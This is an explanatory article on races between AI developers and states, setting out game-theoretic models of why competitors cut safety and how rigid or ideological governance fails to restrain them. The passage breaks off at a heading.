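# Competitive races in advanced AI development, and how rigid or ideological governance fails to manage them

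## What an AI race is and how its governance can fail

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by reaching some level of AI capability before its rivals do. It takes place at the frontier, which means both the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers who build them. Racing means developing as fast as possible, while pacing means slowing down on purpose so that safety work can keep up. That work includes testing a new system, guarding it against theft, and checking that it does what its makers intended.

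Many people inside the race say they would prefer a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down, and the leaders of Anthropic's main American rivals agreed within a day. But a company or government that wants to go carefully may still hurry because it fears that the others will not wait. AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements and company commitments that might hold competitors to a safer pace, has to deal with that fear.

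### The competitors and what they hope to win

*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) names four top American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They compete partly for commercial success. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a race for market share and investors' cash, and points to Anthropic's claim that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest listing in history according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

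Another reason to race is that a lead in AI might grow on its own. One of OpenAI's three core goals is to build an automated AI researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. A company that had one could use it for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. If that process runs fast, a lead of a few months could become much larger.

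The US government has entered the race openly. The Trump administration wrote in the first lines of its July 2025 AI Action Plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits", according to an excerpt published by the think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy* (2025). (The government's own *AI Action Plan* web page has "security" instead of "military" in that sentence.) Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that when reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 about a slowdown, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins."

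China's stated aims look different. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a government intent on state control and on wide use of AI at every level of the economy. OBOZ.UA's *Ставка не на первенство*, a Russian-language summary of the same reporting, lists Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI among the makers of the strongest Chinese models, and gives Beijing's target as AI in 90 percent of economic sectors by 2030. It also lists problems that Beijing hopes AI will ease, including an ageing population and youth unemployment of about 19 percent. Planning officials talk of "new drivers of economic growth" in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). But the Chinese government also has some interest in the frontier itself. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* reports that it intends to explore routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

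AGI usually means a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the four beliefs that together make a state want to race for it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it, while competitors do not, gains a decisive strategic advantage, a term of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.
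- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is already racing, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the second and the last of these beliefs and think that racing is in nobody's interest. They use "race" only for contests with a finishing line, and say there is no such thing as a GDP race. By this definition, companies chasing customers are competing but not racing. Most writers use the word more loosely, for any contest in which being first is an advantage.

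### Why two developers who prefer care both hurry

In a hypothetical race, two developers, A and B, are each about to train a new system. Each chooses to go Careful or Fast without knowing the other's choice. The numbers stand for how much each developer values the result, counting profit, competitive position and its own exposure to accidents.

| | B goes Careful | B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes Careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
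| **A goes Fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is better by 2 either way, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 3 each, although they would have gotten 6 each if both had been careful.

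That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If one developer switched to Careful while its rival stayed fast, its payoff would drop from 3 to 1. This makes the result stable, but not necessarily good for the developers. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by switching to Fast. The two outcomes in which only one developer is careful are not equilibria either, because the careful developer could raise its payoff from 1 to 3 by speeding up.

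The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting (here, going fast) whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation to defect alone (8), the reward for mutual restraint (6), the punishment for mutual defection (3) and the sucker's payoff for restraint against a defector (1). Any four numbers in that order make a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use 4, 3, 2 and 0 to state the view they argue against, and warn against giving much weight to anything beyond the order. Martin thinks the American companies see their own position this way, with none wanting to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage.

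The outcome in the example is a coordination failure, meaning that the parties could together have reached another outcome that they all prefer. The cause is an externality, which is harm that one party's action does to others. When A moves from Careful to Fast, it gains 2 and B loses 5, whichever choice B has made. A has no reason to take B's loss into account. A regulator could make Careful the better choice for each developer by imposing a penalty of more than 2 for going fast, if both were sure they would face it. If a rushed system harmed the public, that would be a further externality, which the table leaves out because it includes only the developers' payoffs.

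In some contests that look like this, both sides do better if both race than if both hold back, so there is no dilemma. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is an example, since two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, while two who both develop safely get only 1 each. The dilemma returns only over the whole race, because the risk of a disaster accumulates. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about 13 percent.

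### When the disaster would hit the racer too

Now suppose a rushed system could fail in a way that hurts its own maker along with everyone else, and that this danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 8 to 5. The other payoffs stay the same.

If its rival is careful, A now gets 6 by being careful and 5 by going fast, so being careful is better. If its rival goes fast, A still gets 1 by being careful and 3 by going fast, so going fast is better. Neither choice dominates, and the game has two equilibria, one where both sides are careful and one where both go fast. It has become an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful and otherwise prefers to go fast.

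Everything then depends on what each developer believes. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be careful. A's expected payoffs are:

- Careful: 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*
- Fast: 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*

Being careful is better when 1 + 5*p* is greater than 3 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. If A is 60 percent confident that the other developer will be careful, it expects 4.0 from care and 4.2 from speed, so it races. At 70 percent it expects 4.5 and 4.4, so it holds back. So two developers who would both rather be careful, and who both know that racing alone no longer benefits them, can still end up racing because each is only fairly sure that the other will be careful.

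The two-thirds threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. A developer that trusts a rival who then races gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. A developer that races against a rival who would have been careful gets 5 instead of 6, a loss of 1. Misplaced trust loses twice as much as misplaced suspicion, so a developer should trust its rival only if the odds that the rival will be careful are better than two to one. Other payoffs would give a different threshold. One could fairly object that the disaster would also strike when both race, so the 3 should be lower too. If it were 2, the threshold would be one half.

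The condition is harder to meet with more competitors. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and one fast rival is enough to leave careful developers with a payoff of 1. If the developer thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to be careful, independently of the others, the chance that all four will be careful is about 66 percent, which is slightly too low to meet the condition.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in one model, in which two states decide whether to race towards an AI far beyond human ability. Losing control of such a system would harm both states, whichever built it. If the states consider that harm small enough, a race is the only stable outcome. If they consider it greater, a mutual pause can become stable too, though each side still fears that the other will cheat. The preprint has not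 been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The same competitors may also be playing both games at once, over different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

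Which game is being played matters for governance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise from B doesn't change A's choice, because A does better by racing even if B is certain to keep its word. Only a change in the payoffs helps. In the assurance game, good information may be enough. The first step of Amodei's plan, which is to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee inside each company, is a way to raise *p*. He calls it the key step for making commitments verifiable. Suspicion lowers *p*. When the American executives called for restraint, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said their real motive was "maintaining market dominance". A Chinese developer who believes that has little reason to expect American developers to take care.

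### No rule, a rigid rule, a rule held as doctrine

If competitors cannot restrain themselves, somebody has to change their payoffs or their expectations from outside. That effort can fail in three ways.

The simplest failure is that no rule exists, which leaves the competitors' incentives unchanged. Legislators work slowly, while the technology advances quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

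Governance can also fail through rigidity, when a rule stays the same after the facts behind it have changed. For example, a country might require an outside safety test for any AI system above a compute threshold, a fixed amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. If developers can build an equally dangerous system with a tenth of the computation two years later, the dangerous systems escape the test, while a large, harmless weather model still has to undergo it. Everyone at the ministry may agree that the threshold no longer works, but only parliament can change it, and parliament will not take up the matter for another three years.

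Governance can also fail through ideology, when people hold a rule, or the refusal of one, as doctrine and don't change it in response to evidence. For example, a minister might believe that any limit on her country's developers hands victory to a foreign rival. She could impose a limit by decree in an afternoon, but when her advisers report that the rival is far behind and has itself slowed down, she concludes that it is hiding its strength. If they had reported that the rival was close behind, she would have taken that as proof too. An official with the opposite doctrine would make the same mistake by keeping a ban in place no matter how many safety tests a system passed.

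The ministry accepts the evidence but cannot act on it, while the minister can act but does not accept the evidence, so a remedy for one does little for the other. An expiry date on the threshold would force parliament to look at the number again, whereas the minister would renew her policy when it expired. To tell the faults apart in a real case, one can ask the people in charge what finding would change their minds, and how long it would then take to change the policy. Sometimes the answer is unclear. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes repeatedly hearing in Washington that the United States could slow down once it was further ahead of China, but finding nobody with a clear answer about how far ahead would be enough. That may reflect doctrine or honest doubt about whether anyone can measure the lead.

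Firmness is different from both faults. A rule should stay the same as long as the facts do, and in the assurance game that stability could raise each side's confidence above two thirds.

### Where the explanations part

Researchers, executives and officials explain the race and its dangers in six main ways. The first is that competition pushes even careful developers to cut back on safety. The second is that shared danger will restrain rivals, and the third is that many actors are drifting toward an outcome none of them chose. The fourth is that a careful developer or state has to stay ahead. The fifth is that belief and ideology drive the race and distort its rules, and the sixth is that rigid rules are a greater danger than the race. People who disagree about these accounts often disagree about values, but much of the dispute is about three questions of fact, each of which bears on the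 example.

- **Do competing developers give up safety for speed?** The table assumes that care costs time and that developers under pressure will save the time. The people best placed to know include the 1,386 employees of frontier companies whose July 2026 statement on pacing appears among the sources of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).
- **Does slowing down hand the lead to a rival?** The careful developer's payoff of 1 assumes that it does. How much a pause would really cost depends on the size of the lead, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months for the United States over China, and on whether the follower can keep its speed when the leader slows.
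- **Can rules bind competitors and still leave room for revision?** A rule gives each side confidence in the other only if neither can drop it at will, and it escapes rigidity only if somebody can change it when the facts change.

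## The view that competition pushes careful developers to cut safety

The two developers in the earlier table could only choose Careful or Fast, and their payoffs were fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each developer choose any amount of safety and calculated how much competition would reduce it. The developers in their model cut safety even though they all know that a disaster would wipe out everything the winner has gained. A journal published the model in 2016, and several later models extend it.

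### How the model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

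A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

The maximum μ determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a team that gives up all its safety gains one point in a contest where capabilities differ by up to ten points, so the cut rarely changes the result. If μ is close to 0, all teams are about equally able, so the least careful one wins and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

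### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The result depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

**Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), it faces a gain and a loss:

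- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the gain is ε*es*/μ.
- In the share 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The loss is ε/*n*.

Gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). In the example this is 2/2 = 1, so both teams are completely safe and the risk of disaster is 0 percent.

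**Each team knows only its own capability, *x*.** A strong team will probably win without taking risks, so cutting safety would endanger a likely victory. A weak team has less to lose. The equilibrium safety level is *s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In the example, this is *x*/2.

To check this, suppose that both teams follow the rule. Each extra point of capability then adds only half a point to the score, so a team that lowers its safety by ε passes any rival up to 2ε more capable. The rival is in that range with probability ε, and winning is worth *s*, so the gain is ε*s*. The loss is ε times *x*/2, the chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* is *x*/2. The more capable team always wins, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and the risk is 33 percent.

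**When everybody knows every capability**, only the leader and the runner-up matter. If the gap between their capabilities is Δ (delta), the runner-up must cut its safety to *s* − Δ to overtake a leader with safety *s*, and *s* − Δ is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is large enough. In the example, the leader is completely safe in the quarter of races where Δ is at least 1. The risk averages 56 percent in the other three quarters, so the overall risk is 42 percent.

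Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5. If each knows only its own capability, the winner chooses safety of 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. If both learn how close they are, the leader has to cut safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 90 percent. The same knowledge can also reduce risk when the gap is wide. With capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4, the risk falls from 20 percent to zero once the teams know where they stand.

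In the example, public knowledge of capabilities does more harm than good because close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes large risks if the runner-up is close. As ability matters more, the danger from weak winners falls faster than the danger from close races. If μ doubles from 2 to 4, the risk falls from 33 to 8 percent with private knowledge, but only from 42 to 23 percent with public knowledge.

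In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had been completely safe. Before they learn their capabilities, two teams that will race with public knowledge each have an expected utility of 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both could commit to complete safety.

In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues write that danger increases the more the teams know. Their formulas don't quite support that, as they acknowledge later in their report. The risk is never higher when teams know nothing than when they know more, but it is sometimes lower when capabilities are public than when they are private. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent when capabilities are public and 56 percent when they are private.

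### More teams and more enmity

These are the risks that the formulas give when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When there is more enmity between teams, winning matters more relative to losing, so they give up more safety for it. Adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects would help. They also suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks gains little, which would raise μ.

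Private knowledge can be an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. The exception disappears at μ = 3, where the risk rises from 8.3 percent with two teams to 16.7 percent with five.

### Luck, crowded races and a negative prize

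In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Research seldom works like that, since a weaker team may find the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Luck matters less as a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, increases. A state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and about 65 percent of the time at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

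When the outcome of a race depends more on luck, cutting safety improves a developer's chance of winning less, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness about capabilities helps early in a race, when progress is unpredictable, and becomes dangerous near the end. This matters for Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators into AI companies, since a report on how capable one company's systems are could show its rivals how close the race is.

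The same model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are as dangerous as the winner's, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. In the example where neither side knows its own or the other's capability, the risk of disaster would rise from 0 to 50 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with history. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup, as the model predicts for a state that thinks it is weak and cannot see its rival's strength. By 1961 the Americans knew that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had only 4, but they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, which is hard to explain by fear of losing. In the paper's account of the atomic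 bomb, American officials accepted more danger as they became surer that a bomb was possible and that Germany might build one. But a note in the paper cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was plainly coming. Competition may have started both efforts, but it does not explain why they continued as they did.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of companies affects the race. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk rise. Beyond a critical number, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained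 that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose a company values winning at 10 and a catastrophe at −20, and whoever builds AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing one. Building it is worth −5 on average, so the company would prefer that nobody build it. But if others will build it anyway, staying out is worth −10. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −7.5, if the company's entry does not add to the danger, so the company joins. Its chief executive could sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

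Giving each company more computing power always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra computing power can make a race between a few companies safer, because they have enough to use for both speed and safety. A government that limited computing power in such a market could raise the risk.

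### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure what drives companies to hurry. In its model, three companies pass through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into making its systems more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, so companies that hurry give their safety researchers less time but don't cut their budgets.

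A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls that amount a hurdle. He measures it in cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period, and his formula is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With his numbers the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, made up of three parts:

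- **Discounting, 0.25.** Profits are worth more sooner than later. Companies that chose one common pace together would still feel this pressure, but no other.
- **Hazard to others, 0.50.** Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- **The contest for the prize, 7.5.** A head start takes some of the prize away from rivals, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from it.

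The racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. At a common pace, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent probability. Removing the contest first, while the companies still ignored the danger to others, would close 91 percent of that gap in risk, but removing it after they already counted all the danger they cause would close only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent. The order matters because a company that counts only a third of the danger in effect triples the weight of every reason to hurry, including the prize.

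These figures describe a scenario and depend heavily on its inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research. When he lowers the 75 percent to 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, and the hazard to others accounts for more. Below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard to others would push companies past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the figure for a rapid takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but someone who accepts the researchers' figure cannot use his breakdown to attribute the gap to the contest.

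Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors increase the danger, though he gives each new company its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed amount. In his scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. He also finds that if all companies published their technical findings immediately, they would slow to the common pace, because none could get ahead. This is consistent with the result about public capabilities in *Racing to the Precipice*, because teams that know each other's strength can still compete for a lead, which sharing every discovery would eliminate. Gan adds that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

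### One choice and one winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot change it. They describe the equilibrium as the end of a ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. Real developers can also raise safety again after a bad test or a near miss. Models in which rivals respond to each other over time, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, leave more room for restraint. Laboratory experiments can test whether people in a race cut safety as the equations predict.

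The prize may also be less one-sided than the model assumes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that coming second has advantages. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. The paper cites studies that find these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. In such a race, a company far in front has less reason to give up safety for speed, although companies that are close together would still be under pressure to do so.

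Sharing the prize would make the race safer even if only one team could win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the original model a pledge that the winner will give a fixed part of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, so the pledge works like a reduction in enmity. If companies pledged half and valued the donations as much as their own profits, effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. In the table, that lowers the risk for two teams with public capabilities from 42 to 23 percent. Most companies would value donations less than profits, so the real effect would be smaller. Bova and colleagues also warn that a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

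### Whether customers and courts can reward safety

Many industries reward speed without racing to the bottom on safety. A drug company gains a lot by reaching the market first, yet it still runs years of trials. Askell and colleagues attribute this to what companies lose when their products are unsafe. Customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, a serious accident damages a company's reputation, injured people sue, and regulators can keep a product off the market. Companies therefore bear much of the cost of the harm they might cause, which limits how far competition can lower safety.

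The original model leaves all of this out, but a court can be added to it. Take the two teams with *e* = 1, μ = 2 and public capabilities, and suppose that a winner whose system causes a disaster must pay a penalty as large as the prize. A runner-up that overtakes with safety *s* now has an expected payoff of *s* − (1 − *s*), which is negative when *s* is less than one half, so it would rather lose than go that low. The leader can then set its safety at one half plus its lead without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 11 percent.

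Customers who value safety can also reduce the risk. If they offset half of the score a team loses by taking precautions, each unit of safety lowers the team's score by half a point, which has the same effect as doubling μ to 4. The risk then falls from 42 to 23 percent.

So the objection is sound within the model, and race theorists must argue that these rewards would fail for advanced AI. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, make most of that argument themselves. They expect competition to lower safety even where markets and courts work, and they think both are weaker for AI than for drugs or cars.

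The court's penalty is limited because a disaster in the model reduces everybody's payoff to zero, leaving the winner nothing to pay with. Smaller disasters raise a milder version of this problem. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has little reason to weigh the rest. Liability can make companies careful about accidents they would survive, such as a faulty medical assistant or a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian, but it is weakest for the catastrophes that worry race theorists most.

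Customers can reward only the safety they can judge. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system usually cannot tell how likely the system is to fail, and the developer may not know either. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents does not help if the first serious accident is irreversible. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that customers may care more about features than about safety. It gives the example of algorithmic trading, which firms adopted widely for its speed before markets had adequate circuit breakers, and this contributed to sudden crashes.

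Regulation could enforce safety where customers and courts cannot, as it does for drugs, but regulators would need to understand the technology and keep up with it. AI companies can also move to another country fairly easily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but argues that this is difficult beyond a single state's borders. Officials who fear falling behind a rival power might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of a system. If a government is itself racing, its regulators and courts are unlikely to stop it.

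## The view that shared danger can restrain rivals

Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did, which would make their contest an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

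In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut safety even though a disaster would ruin them all. But those teams could not watch a rival and respond, and the case for restraint depends largely on being able to respond.

It also depends on how much there is to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid recursive self-improvement, the fastest route to a decisive lead, is also a likely way to lose control of AI systems, in which case no human would hold the advantage. Rivals could also use cyberattacks, or the threat of them, to hold back a leader that rushed ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider these arguments conclusive, since AI might help developers block such attacks.

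### Two firms that can change their speed

Two months after *Racing to Ruin*, the same two economists published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A firm at speed 0 has paused, while a firm at speed 1 is racing and adds one unit to its capability each year. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in the institutions that oversee AI, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

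The frontier is the capability of the leading firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard λ is the rate at which disasters occur, and it stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α (alpha), and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by β (beta). Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

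The racing strategy is to go at speed 1 whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- **Level with each other.** They race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are already above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless it is so far behind that racing on is worth more.
- **Behind.** The firm races until it catches up.
- **Ahead.** The firm may race a little further, but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. If its lead or the danger is already too large for waiting to pay, it keeps racing.

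### Three levels of danger

Suppose *r* is 0.15 a year, *g* is 0.5 and joint profit growth, α − β, is 0.10. The firms start level at the safety threshold, and the hazard above it, λ, is constant. If both pace forever, their profits grow at 0.05 a year, and each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, profits grow at the full 0.10 but a disaster may end them, so each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ) times its current annual profit. This multiple is 14.3 when λ is 0.02, 10 when it is 0.05 and 6.7 when it is 0.10.

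At a hazard of 0.10 (a little under a 10 percent chance of disaster each year), both firms therefore prefer pacing together to racing together. But that preference does not make joint pacing an equilibrium, because each firm decides separately and weighs what it would lose by slowing down.

If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)(α − β) in yearly profit growth, which is 0.05 here. If one firm slows alone, it loses (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress keeps cutting into its profits. These two losses are the cutoffs in the main theorem of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and above the upper cutoff, only pacing is.

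With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, the upper cutoff is 0.15:

| Hazard per year | Value of racing forever | Value of pacing forever | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02** | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| **0.05** | 10 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| **0.10** | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| **0.20** | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.10, slowing together gives up 0.05 a year and removes a danger of 0.10, so it is worthwhile. Slowing alone gives up 0.15 and at best removes the same danger, so it is not. Each firm therefore does best by matching the other, and two firms that would both prefer to slow together can stay stuck in a race. At a hazard of 0.20, racing is no longer stable, because a firm that was ahead would gain by slowing to the safe pace for a while even if its rival never slowed.

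The upper cutoff depends on how much the firms hurt each other. If α were 0.15 and β were 0.05, joint growth would still be 0.10 and the table would stay the same. But the upper cutoff would fall to 0.075, so a hazard of 0.10 would be enough to make racing unstable. When rivalry is fierce, a firm loses more by being the first to stop racing, even if the firms' possible joint gains are the same.

In the middle region, each firm can hold the other to the slower pace by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is credible because it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, so carrying out the threat would be in a firm's own interest.

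Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and pacing would be the only stable strategy at a hazard of 0.10. This result rests on favorable assumptions, however, because the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do and costs them nothing. If safety researchers need the newest systems, a pause would slow their work too.

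### Starting late

The example began with the frontier at the safety threshold. If the frontier is already above it, firms that pause have to wait for safety to catch up, and their existing systems stay dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 0.10, waiting is worth more than racing only if it takes less than about 3.2 years. If the wait is longer, two firms that are level will race, although both would have paced if they had started at the threshold. Shared danger therefore restrains firms less when they have already gone far beyond what they can make safe.

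Self-interest doesn't always favour the safest course either. In the example, at a hazard of 0.10, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that both firms could earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each would accept the other's risky turn because it expected one of its own later. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, more of them would pace.

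### What rivals cannot see

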